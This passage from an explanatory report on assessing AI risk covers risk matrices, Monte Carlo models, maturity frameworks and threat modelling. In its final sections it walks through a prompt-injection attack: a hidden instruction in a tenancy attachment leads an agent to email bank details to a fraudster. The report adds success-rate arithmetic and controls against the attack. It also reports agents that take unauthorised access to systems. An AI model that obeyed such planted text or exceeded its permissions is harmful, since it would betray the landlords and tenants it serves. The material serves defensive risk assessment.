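### Attackers who adapt

Fraudsters change their methods in response to a new filter, whereas rainfall isn't affected by a new flood wall. If the letting agency strips hidden text from incoming emails, a fraudster can put the same instruction in an attached tenancy form. The number of successful attacks last year depended on that year's attackers and defences, so it may be a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack next year.

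Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. This count doesn't measure the likelihood of an attack on the agency's system, because the competitors were trying to break the models and most of the agency's tenants aren't. But it does show that a low failure rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

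The same applies to controls. "Machine unlearning" is a family of methods for removing dangerous abilities from a model after training. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing methods suppress those abilities in most situations, but hostile users can easily restore them through prompting or further training. A single effectiveness rating can't describe how these methods perform in both cases.

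Attackers also link the matrix's two axes, likelihood and severity. If the agency lets its model change the bank account that receives tenants' rent, a successful attack does more damage, and the larger potential gain may attract more attackers. The likelihood rating may therefore need to rise along with the severity rating.

### One flaw in every copy

Suppose 1,000 letting agencies use the same model, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious data leak. If the leaks are independent, about ten agencies suffer one each year, and a year without any leak is extremely unlikely. If every leak instead comes from a single flaw in the shared model, each year there is a 99 per cent chance that no agency suffers a leak and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

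Each agency would fill in its own matrix the same way whether leaks happened independently or at every agency at once, and the average number of leaks is ten a year in both cases. But the two cases are completely different for an insurer, a regulator or the developer. One agency's likelihood rating cannot be scaled up without knowing how closely the agencies' failures are linked, and its severity scale has no category for a disaster that hits every agency at once. Real systems fall somewhere between the two cases because agencies use different settings and controls.

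Even within one organisation, software can repeat a mistake faster than staff can stop it. Murphy and Matthews recall that Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in an hour when a flawed algorithm made mistaken purchases across 150 stocks. Knight's algorithm was not a general-purpose model, but an AI agent with permission to make payments could repeat an error in the same way.

### Ratings that go out of date

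A risk rating goes out of date when a system's permissions change. It can also go out of date when the vendor updates the model, even if the letting agency has changed nothing.

Developers have a similar problem before release. Ziosi and colleagues explain that evaluators may test a model with less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small differences in prompt wording can also change the results. A low score may therefore underestimate what the model will do once someone connects it to better software.

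The experts whom Jackson and colleagues consulted generally agreed that a substantive change in the evidence should trigger an update, even if none is scheduled. Examples include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or an assumption that turns out to be false. They also suggested recording the evidence behind every assumption to make it easier to see which ones a new development has overturned. However, participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

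The boundary of acceptable risk can also shift with each release. Ziosi and colleagues report that many frontier developers now judge "marginal risk", the difference between a new system's risk and a baseline, which might be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If a developer accepts a 10 per cent increase over the previous model each time, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original, although no single release broke the rule. Requiring each new system to be at least as safe as the last would prevent this, and European transport regulation uses a principle of that kind. The requirement would not help if a developer could choose a competitor's riskier model as the baseline.

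### Different harms to different people

Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, physical injuries, damage to society such as the erosion of trust, and violations of rights such as privacy. They say these harms "may seem incommensurable", meaning they may have no common measure. Some are hard to estimate even on their own. A developer can put a rough cost on a cyberattack, but it is harder to choose a severity category for a hiring tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of disabled applicants.

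Anyone who put all these harms on one severity scale, as the American military did for its own hazards, would have to decide how much unfair treatment is as bad as a death. They would be deciding for people in many countries and occupations who never agreed to the comparison.

The averages can also hide who bears the harm. Suppose the hospital's triage tool misreads one description in 200. The error rate could be one in 360 for nine-tenths of patients and one in 40 for the remaining tenth, who might be describing their symptoms in a language the model handles badly. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that language models are less safe and perform worse in languages with little training data. The hospital's matrix would have a single likelihood rating for everyone, although one group is nine times as likely to be misread as the other.

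Some safety standards let a reduction in one risk make up for an increase in another. That can make sense when the same people experience both changes. It is harder to defend if most patients get faster treatment but a minority face more dangerous delays.

### Estimating probabilities and losses directly

The strongest alternative is to drop the categories and estimate probabilities and losses numerically. Krisper recommends abandoning risk matrices for this reason. Numbers with real units can validly be multiplied and added, and a range can show how uncertain an estimate is.

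Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident by breaking the accident down into smaller events. A *fault tree* starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts with an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through what might happen next. Engineers assign a probability to each branch and then combine the probabilities.

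A *scenario model* for AI applies the same idea to a chain of events that leads from a model's abilities to a harm. The letting agency could build a small one for the fraudster who hides an instruction in an email. For each step, its staff give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value. In this example, the figures are invented: the agency receives 5 to 50 such emails a year, the model follows the hidden instruction in 1 to 20 per cent of them, and the clerk misses 5 to 50 per cent of the resulting bad drafts.

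In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer then draws a value for each input, multiplies the three and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle result is one successful fraud in about nine years, and 90 per cent fall between one in about 80 years and one a year. That range covers nearly all of both "rare" and "unlikely" on the agency's matrix, but someone would have had to pick one.

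To get from frequencies to money, the agency also needs to estimate the loss. To keep the example simple, suppose there is a fixed 10 per cent chance of one successful fraud a year, and the agency is 90 per cent sure that it would cost between £1,000 and £50,000. A *loss exceedance curve* shows the chance of losing at least a given amount:

| Loss in a year | Chance of losing at least this much |
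|---|---|
| £1,000 | 9.5% |
| £7,000 | 5% |
| £20,000 | 1.9% |
| £50,000 | 0.5% |

The agency can compare the curve with its risk tolerance. If it accepts no more than a 1 per cent chance of losing £20,000 or more, this design fails. A control that halved the chance of fraud would bring the risk just under the limit, but a matrix could easily give the design the same rating with or without the control.

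### A published model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

In 2025, Steve Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to nine cybersecurity scenarios. Jackson and colleagues explain that each model divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. AI can change four kinds of input to the model: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage a successful attack does.

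The evidence about AI's abilities comes from Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of standard cybersecurity tasks. Scores on these tasks don't measure the probability of a real attack, so Barrett and colleagues had to translate them. They used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists, and also asked language models to act as simulated experts. The method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues developed, turns the estimates into probability distributions and runs a Monte Carlo simulation to produce a range for the expected damage per year.

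The researchers found that AI raised the risk across the types of attack they modelled, but for different reasons. In some scenarios it gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. These differences affect which controls are useful. For example, checking who gets access to a model may keep out novices but do little about a skilled group that already has access.

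Because the inputs are multiplied, modest changes compound. If, for illustration, AI raised each of the four by 20 per cent, the expected damage would roughly double, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. For the same reason, a small error in translating a test score can have a large effect on the final estimate.

### What the numbers solve and what they leave

Krisper admits that a quantitative assessment can leave out an important factor just as a matrix can. The other obstacles fare differently:

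| Obstacle | What a quantitative model can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Few failure records | Show the uncertainty as a range | Much of the range still comes from judgement |
| Unlisted uses | Make the listed scenarios explicit | A missing scenario adds nothing to the total |
| Adaptive attackers | Include responses by attackers and defenders | Most current models describe one moment |
| Shared flaws | Represent failures that happen together | Most current models assume independence |
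| Changing systems | Recalculate quickly with new inputs | Someone has to notice the change and find new evidence |
| Different harms and victims | Give each harm or group its own estimate | No calculation decides how to compare them |

Assuming that inputs are independent can make the estimated range far too narrow. In the letting agency's example, a new trick might fool both the model and the clerk, and then attract more fraudsters. If the three inputs rose and fell together perfectly, the middle estimate would stay the same, but the range would widen to between one fraud in 400 years and five a year. Jackson and colleagues say that AI's abilities at different steps of an attack are likely to be highly correlated. Accounting for these correlations quickly becomes difficult as inputs are added, because five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten have 45.

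*Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, are one way to handle such links. Users can update them as evidence arrives. However, they need many estimates. If an event depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, a full table needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

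Expert elicitation is also limited, because few people understand both AI and a specialist field such as biosecurity, and collecting their estimates properly takes time and money. Language models are cheaper and sometimes give estimates close to those of human experts. But using them to judge the danger of similar models is circular, and Jackson and colleagues say the models' accuracy on these questions still needs to be established.

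The most serious weakness is that nobody can check the full risk models against outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models cover have not happened. Researchers can still test parts of a model. They might give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they perform and compare the result with the experts' estimate. They can also vary each input to see which ones affect the model's result most. A model can pass all these tests and still omit the scenario that eventually occurs.

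Jackson and Murray each led one of the two main proposals that their joint review compares, so the review isn't independent. Its criticisms are more persuasive because Jackson and Murray are criticizing their own work. The review excludes algorithmic bias and job losses, so it offers little evidence that these methods would work for a hiring tool.

For the risks it covers, quantitative modelling is still an improvement on a matrix. It exposes the assumptions, so two people who disagree can find the input they disagree about. Its estimates can be useful even when they are far from exact. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ by a factor of ten and still lead to the same conclusion about which of two controls would prevent more of it.

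### Why the field keeps several methods

The workshop participants moved towards using several risk models instead of seeking a single best one, partly because different decisions need different kinds of estimate. Someone setting a safety limit may need a cautious upper bound, while someone choosing between two controls may only need to know which works better. Comparing models with different assumptions can also show which assumption is causing a disagreement.

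Agreement between AI risk models is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same experts and test scores. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers average several models and give more weight to those that predict better. Forecasters can set these weights because they find out every day whether it rained, but AI risk modellers have no comparable record.

Bengio and colleagues list 14 practices for analysing and evaluating the risks of general-purpose AI. One is the risk matrix, and some developers include basic versions in their safety frameworks. Others include probabilistic risk assessment, audits, field tests, impact assessments and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. These methods produce different kinds of information. A red team can find a way to break into a system without estimating how often criminals will use it, and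 a field test can reveal everyday errors that no attacker caused.

The list doesn't prove that every method is necessary, and some entries, such as risk tolerance, are not ways of measuring risk. Bengio and colleagues add that not every method will suit every developer or deployer. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers choose how to express their risk estimates, whether as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate form. But Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

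## What does a maturity assessment tell the decision-maker?

The letting agency's estimate of fraud depended partly on how often its clerk misses a bad draft. That rate reflects the agency's staff and routines more than the model, and the vendor's test results would not show it. Maturity frameworks grade an organisation's staff and routines, usually on a scale of three to five levels.

### Grading the organisation and grading the technology

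Maturity levels are easy to confuse with technology readiness levels, which grade the system. NASA devised the readiness scale for space technology, and it now has nine levels. They run from level 1, where researchers have only observed the basic principles behind a technology, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in a real mission. In between, a technology moves up by working in conditions increasingly close to actual use, so its level depends on the job. For example, a language model that has tidied meeting notes for two years still has no record in emergency triage.

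An organisation and its technology can get very different maturity grades. A bank can install a fraud detector that has worked well elsewhere for years, even if nobody there knows who should act on its alerts. A hospital with excellent procedures can buy a prototype for ranking patients that has never been used on real ones.

### The MITRE AI Maturity Model

MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government. Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues (2023), in *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide*, set out a model for organisations that want to adopt AI. They drew on commercial maturity models, an older appraisal method from Carnegie Mellon University and NIST's work on AI standards. The model has six areas, or "pillars", and 20 dimensions:

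| Area | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Ethical, equitable and responsible use | Responsible, governable and contestable; transparency; human-centric, fair and equitable |
| Strategy and resources | AI strategic plan; partnerships; governance |
| Organisation | Culture; organisational structure; workforce development |
| Technology enablers | AI innovation; test and evaluation; AI platforms |
| Data | Architecture; security and privacy; AI data governance; accessibility |
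| Performance and application | Usage and adoption; solution monitoring; robust and reliable; user trust |

Each dimension has five levels. The next table defines each level, both in general and for solution monitoring, which covers what happens after a system goes live.

| Level | The organisation in general | Solution monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Isolated projects, with no shared strategy or leadership | No systematic way to spot problems or respond to them |
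| 2. Engaged | Pilot projects and rudimentary governance, with practices that vary between teams | Teams are working on monitoring techniques for particular uses |
| 3. Defined | Approved policies and training for the whole organisation | A defined process covers errors, instability, discrimination, data leaks and security weaknesses |
| 4. Managed | Leaders collect measurements and base decisions on them | Staff use the anomalies they find to direct corrections |
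| 5. Optimized | Continual improvement based on those measurements | Data on anomalies leads to better monitoring and response everywhere |

The organisation first sets the assessment's scope, which may be a whole agency, a department or a single project. It then chooses a team that knows the relevant dimensions and a leader with the authority to decide the maturity level for each one. The team gathers evidence using the guide's examples for each dimension, which for solution monitoring include security documents and monitoring results. Team members answer 20 multiple-choice questions, one per dimension, and record the evidence. They debate the answers, and the leader makes the final choice. The accompanying tool produces a score and a chart, but the guide does not explain how the score is calculated.

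Some of the rules make it harder to get a flattering result. If several units are relevant to a dimension, the whole organisation receives the level of the weakest one. A hospital with excellent monitoring in radiology and none in the emergency department is therefore at level 1. However, if a specialist team does the job for everyone, that team's level counts for the whole organisation. The assessment team also has to judge each practice as it applies to AI. Having a data security policy for ordinary software isn't enough, because it may not cover attacks that exploit the way a model learns or processes its inputs.

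Assessors still have plenty of room to grade generously. One knowledgeable person may carry out the whole assessment, particularly for a small project, and much of the suggested evidence consists of strategies, policies and plans. These documents can show that someone designed a procedure, but not that staff follow it.

The five level descriptions for AI data governance are word for word the same as those for governance, and the top two for "robust and reliable" are the same as those for solution monitoring. An organisation that answers consistently therefore gets credit twice for the same practice.

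A more basic difficulty is that a higher grade can reflect enthusiasm for AI as well as care. High adoption is one of the signs of level 4, and the culture dimension includes an "adaptive and risk-tolerant culture". An organisation can therefore move up partly by using more AI, which gives it more systems that can fail. This makes sense for a model whose purpose is successful adoption. Carnegie Mellon University says the adoption maturity model that its Software Engineering Institute developed with the consultancy Accenture is similarly meant to help organisations get "predictable, meaningful value" from AI. But a decision-maker worried about harm needs to know which dimensions produced the grade.

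Bloedorn and colleagues say that the right target level depends on the organisation's mission, and that reaching level 5, the top level, in every dimension may be impractical or irrelevant. They suggest repeating the assessment every six to 12 months.

### OWASP's assessment and ISO certification

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, released its AI Maturity Assessment in August 2025, according to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*. OWASP cites MITRE's work as a forerunner and built the assessment on its own earlier model for software. Cyber Compliance Watch lists eight domains for the assessment: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each has three levels, from improvised practices to continuous improvement. Threat modelling comes under design and incident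 response under operations.

The result is a profile of the organisation's practices, not a certification. Centraleyes' *OWASP AIMA* describes the process as a self-assessment with no formal approval, so a company that reports level 2 for operations is normally reporting its own opinion. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, tries to limit this problem in its own five-stage model. Its *How mature is your AI security posture?* tells users to rate a practice no higher than stage 2 without documented evidence.

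Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 requires an outside judgement. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. According to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, the standard has 38 controls under nine objectives. Organisations select from these controls and record their choices in a "statement of applicability", so two certified companies may have different controls.

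DQS, a certification body, describes a two-stage independent audit, followed by a certificate and periodic checks. A companion standard from ISO (2025) sets extra requirements for certification bodies. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board, quotes one that bars them from consulting for the clients they certify. The ban covers advice on AI management systems, information security, data protection and risk management, and it prevents auditors from approving their own advice.

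An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation's management system met the standard when the auditors examined it. It does not certify that any model is safe or that a particular use is wise. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act, which targets individual systems. CyberSaint adds that certification creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. A certified hospital could therefore still break the law with its triage tool.

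### How a high average can hide a missing practice

JetStream, a security company, publishes the scoring rule for its online maturity assessment. A domain's score is the average score of its answered questions, and the overall score is the average of the domain scores. The overall score determines the maturity stage.

Suppose the hospital uses this rule for an assessment with eight domains and five questions in each. It scores 90 per cent on 39 of the 40 questions. The other question, in the operations domain, is whether staff have a rehearsed plan for an AI system that starts to fail. They have none, so the hospital scores zero on that question.

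The operations domain gets (4 × 90 + 0)/5 = 72 per cent, and the overall score is (7 × 90 + 72)/8 = 87.75 per cent. Having no plan lowers the hospital's overall score by just over two points. If the team leaves the question blank, the rule excludes it and the overall score rises to 90 per cent.

JetStream argues that weak domains meaningfully lower the total score, and its tool highlights the three lowest-scoring domains. Operations would be the lowest here, so a manager could find the gap in the detailed results, but a board that saw only the overall stage would miss it.

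Suppose the vendor updates the triage model on a Friday evening, and the share of patients it misreads rises from one in 200 to one in 20. A nurse notices strange rankings within the hour, but she doesn't know who may switch the tool off, and the manager who knows is away until Monday morning. None of the hospital's 39 good answers shortens that delay. With 200 arrivals a day, the model misreads about 25 patients over the 60 hours. If the nurse could have stopped it after one hour, the expected number would have been less than one.

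### Grading the developers of frontier models

Outsiders have also graded the companies that build the most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 developers. These frameworks are published policies on how a company will manage catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds at which it promises stronger safeguards. The figures below come from the study's 2026 revision.

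The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria in four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, and the researchers weighted the criteria within it by how important they judged them to be. A score of 0 per cent on a criterion means the framework doesn't mention it, and 100 per cent means it meets the highest possible standard. A framework scores lower where the company writes that it "may" do something than where it writes that it "will".

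Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting practices that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

Within decision-making, the companies did best at setting out how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent on this. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75 per cent, with clear criteria and named decision-makers. xAI and Cohere scored 10 per cent.

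The frameworks were much vaguer about what would stop a launch. No company scored above 50 per cent for a policy of halting development when it cannot achieve the required safeguards, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. None expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Seven scored zero on internal audit. A developer can therefore hold a well-organised launch meeting without having defined when a launch must stop.

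These grades measure written commitments, which may differ from practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, a public document about a model and its testing. Another developer might have strong internal procedures that it has never published. A company can also earn points for a bad process, such as a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Frameworks also change. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version behind its score and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, publishing a long explanation.

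The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. Meta scores 21 per cent in this study and Google DeepMind 20, while the website AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other graders include things such as safety research. They took their criteria from an earlier paper that three of them co-wrote. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

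### How maturity affects harm

An organisation's habits affect whether its controls work. Suppose the letting agency's model writes 50 harmful drafts a year. A trained clerk with enough time might catch 45 of them and let five through. A clerk who has to approve 300 drafts before lunch might catch only 25. The agency could truthfully report that "a person reviews every email" in both cases, but it would send five times as many harmful emails with the rushed clerk.

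Habits also affect how long a failure lasts. The triage tool harmed more patients with every hour it stayed on, so the total depended on how quickly somebody with the authority to act noticed the problem.

A maturity assessment therefore provides useful evidence for estimating how well the controls will work and how long a failure will continue, both of which feed into a harm estimate. It is less useful for harms that are complete as soon as they happen. If the agency emails a tenant's new address to her violent former partner, excellent monitoring may reveal the error within a minute, but the agency cannot undo the disclosure.

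### Does greater maturity lead to fewer incidents?

This reasoning is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Bloedorn and colleagues cite a 2020 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, which found that building up infrastructure, talent and strategy raised the likelihood of significant financial benefits from AI by 19 per cent. Learning between people and AI systems raised it by another 34 per cent. The study measured financial benefits, and a company can profit from a system that harms other people.

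In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, acknowledged that no large, long-term study had yet compared incident rates between organisations using frameworks with specific technical controls, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents, and those using broader governance frameworks. He considered the field too new for such a comparison (Help Net Security, *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*).

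Koyejo still expects specific controls to work better. He compares them to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. He says it reduced security breaches in ways that general policy commitments could not. The analogy is reasonable, but it supports individual controls more than overall maturity grades. He also says that early adopters of technical AI standards report faster procurement and easier audits, but these benefits don't show that incidents are less frequent. Koyejo also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Virtue AI, which has published a case study on applying such controls.

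There is better evidence that many organisations would struggle to notice a failure. Help Net Security reports survey results in which 80 per cent of organisations had seen risky behaviour from AI agents, such as unauthorised access to systems. Only 21 per cent of executives had a complete view of what their agents were permitted to do, which tools they used or which data they accessed. These results do not compare mature organisations with immature ones, and a certificate may not solve the problem. According to the article, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework do not cover technical measures such as logging prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that a model reads. A certified letting agency might therefore have a risk committee but keep no record of the fraudster's emails.

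Even a large comparison of incident rates could mislead. Suppose two hospitals each have 40 serious AI errors a year, but the one with good monitoring finds 30 and the other finds five. The hospital with good monitoring would look six times as dangerous. Mature organisations may also attempt riskier uses because they are confident they can manage the risks. For a fair study, researchers would have to compare organisations that use AI for similar work. They would also have to look for errors in the same way at each one, for example by having outside reviewers check a random sample of outputs.

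### Mistaking a maturity level for permission

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes its AI maturity model as "a structural map for the security program". The model helps an organisation decide where to invest, which is a different task from deciding whether a particular system should rank patients. If a hospital treats a level 4 maturity rating as permission to deploy, it approves both its meeting-notes tool and its triage tool.

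The hospital might also rely on an assessment of its vendor. Organisations that provide, develop or use AI can all seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001 (IEC, 2025), so a vendor may present its certificate during a sale. The vendor's auditors did not check whether the hospital has enough nurses to review the rankings or anyone to call on a Saturday night.

A maturity grade can also go out of date between assessments. An organisation that follows MITRE's advice repeats its assessment once or twice a year, but an administrator can give an AI agent access to the payments system in an afternoon. The grade stays the same, even though staff may never have practised the controls that the new permission requires.

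Treating a low level as a ban is also a mistake. The letting agency would probably be at level 1 in most of MITRE's dimensions, since it has no AI strategy, university partners or data architecture. It could still reasonably let the model suggest viewing times for a clerk to confirm. Reaching level 3 first would take the four-person business months of paperwork and do little for its tenants.

When a launch depends on reaching a certain level, the assessors also have a reason to score generously, and under MITRE's method one team leader settles every answer. Whoever approves the triage tool should therefore ask for evidence of the few practices its safety depends on. That could include when the night staff last practised switching it off, how long it took them, and whether they could still put the patients in the right order without it.

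## What does a threat framework tell the decision-maker?

A threat framework helps the decision-maker list the ways an attacker could do harm, ideally with a control against each. Some threat frameworks are methods for examining a system, and others are catalogues of attacks that people have tried or demonstrated elsewhere. A hospital that has practised switching off its triage tool is ready for a failure, but the drill doesn't show how somebody could cause one, so the hospital would usually use threat modelling to find out.

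### Modelling the threats to one system

Until now, a clerk at the letting agency has approved every draft its language model writes. Suppose the owner wants the model to open attachments, look up tenancy records and send routine replies by itself. This would make it an *agent*, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. Before she allows this, she can model the threats in five steps.

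She starts by drawing the system, with boxes for the inbox, the model, the tenancy records and the outgoing mail, and arrows for the data that moves between them. The model runs on the vendor's computers, so two of the arrows show data leaving the building.

Next, she marks every place where text from outsiders gets in. Emails and attachments are obvious. The tenancy records are easier to miss, but tenants typed parts of them into application forms, so an attacker could have planted something there months ago.

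She then lists who might attack and what they want. A fraudster wants bank details, and a violent man wants his former partner's new address. Nobody can name every possible attacker, so *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) groups attackers by the access they have. One kind can tamper with the model or other software before it reaches the user. Another can only send requests to the finished system, and a third is an insider with permission to handle its data.

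The fourth step is to trace each attacker's path, often with an *attack tree*, which *ThreatForest* (2026) says Schneier introduced in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. To get the address, the violent man could trick the model into sending it, log in with a clerk's stolen password, or ring the office and pretend to be a solicitor. Any one of these is enough, so blocking the first leaves him two other ways in. But the first branch works only if every step in it succeeds, so blocking any one step closes it. His message must reach the model, the model must follow it, and the agent must be able both to read the address and to send it to him.

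Last, the owner matches controls to the paths and lists the paths that have none. The phone call stays on her list even though it doesn't involve AI.

A small business could do all this in an afternoon. For large systems the work is slow and requires scarce expertise, and *ThreatForest* cites industry surveys in which organisations skipped threat modelling or did it only for their most critical systems. The paper presents software that drafts attack trees from a system's source code. The software should help developers more than buyers like the letting agency, which doesn't have the vendor's code.

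### STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists

An owner who has never modelled threats may not know what to look for. STRIDE, a general method that came out of Microsoft in 1999, gives her six kinds of threat to consider for each box and arrow in the drawing:

| Kind of threat | A question for the letting agency |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could a fraudster pass himself off as a landlord? |
| Tampering | Could someone alter the records that the model reads? |
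| Repudiation | Could someone deny sending a request because the agency kept no log? |
| Information disclosure | Could one tenant obtain another's details? |
| Denial of service | Could a flood of long documents stop the system or run up its costs? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could someone who may only send emails make use of the agent's access to the records? |

STRIDE works for almost any software because it lists no particular attacks. That is also a weakness here, because someone who doesn't know that a document can carry instructions to a language model could answer all six questions without considering that attack.

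MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, supplies that kind of knowledge. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue for ordinary computer networks. In ATLAS, a *tactic* is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or extracting data, and a *technique* is a way of doing it. One technique can serve several tactics. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a version of the ATLAS table that lists prompt injection under four tactics: initial access, persistence, privilege escalation and defence evasion. ATLAS also includes case studies of how attackers or researchers combined techniques against real systems.

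According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 counting sub-techniques. Two of the tactics are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access an attacker has to the model, since an attacker with a copy of it can do far more than one who can only send it questions. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations (ATLAS's term for controls) in ATLAS.

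The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 112 techniques and sub-techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release, and the number of techniques rose by about half in eight months. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so a threat model should record which release it is based on.

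A list of 170 techniques is a lot for a four-person agency. OWASP, the security community behind one of the maturity assessments, publishes much shorter lists. Its third Top 10 for applications built on language models appeared in August 2026. The ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026):

| 2026 rank | Risk | What it means | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 |
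| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model or component from outside is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or blocks the service | 10 |
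| 7 | Misinformation | A false but credible answer influences a decision or action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders obtain instructions or other text meant only for the model | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The searchable store of documents behind the model has flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

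OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents that December. Its first entry, "agent goal hijack", covers cases in which hidden prompts made office assistants secretly extract data. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes other incidents behind the list, including one in which false information in one agent spread through whole workflows. Invicti explains that the older list covers the model as a component of an application, while the newer one covers it as an actor with tools and memory. The older list may be enough if the letting agency's model only drafts emails, but the agency needs both once the model can send them.

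### A hidden instruction and the controls that stop it

Suppose the fraudster applies for a flat and attaches a reference letter with a line the clerk can't see, which gives an instruction to email a landlord's bank details to him. The agent opens the letter to summarise it. Its language model receives the agency's instructions and the letter as one stretch of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. If the model follows the hidden line, the agent looks up the landlord's details and emails them to the fraudster. In OWASP's terms, this attack begins with prompt injection, succeeds because of excessive agency and ends in the disclosure of sensitive information.

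The agency can intervene at each step:

| Step in the attack | A control | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden line reaches the model | Remove hidden text from attachments | The instruction may be in visible text or an image |
| The model obeys it | Use a model and filters trained to ignore instructions in documents | Some attempts still succeed |
| The agent looks up the landlord | Limit it to records that the current task needs | Those records may themselves be sensitive |
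| The agent sends the email | Let it write only to addresses already on file for that tenancy | An attacker may have taken over one of those mailboxes |

The first two controls make each attempt less likely to succeed, but the fraudster can keep trying. Suppose the filter catches 90 per cent of hidden instructions and the model ignores 95 per cent of the rest. One letter then has a 1 in 200 chance of working. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 39 per cent with 100 letters and above 99 per cent with 1,000.

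The last two controls differ from the others because ordinary software can enforce them outside the model. If the mail server refuses unknown addresses, the fraudster's thousandth letter fails there just as the first did, even if the model obeyed every one. OWASP's main advice to developers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. OWASP (2026) has also taken over an Agent Control Standard, which is meant to enforce such limits while an agent runs.

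An agent's long-term memory is a concern as well as attachments. Invicti points out that an instruction saved there can affect every later session that reads it. Even if the agency deletes the fraudster's letter, his instruction might remain in the agent's notes on how to handle references.

Tight permissions also make the agent less useful. A new applicant isn't on file, so the clerk has to answer him instead of the agent. The owner might accept this and let the agent reply only to current tenants, leaving all other email for a person. The owner would then have changed the terms of the deployment because of the threat model, which a "high" or "medium" rating would not have prompted by itself.

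### From a threat to a list of controls

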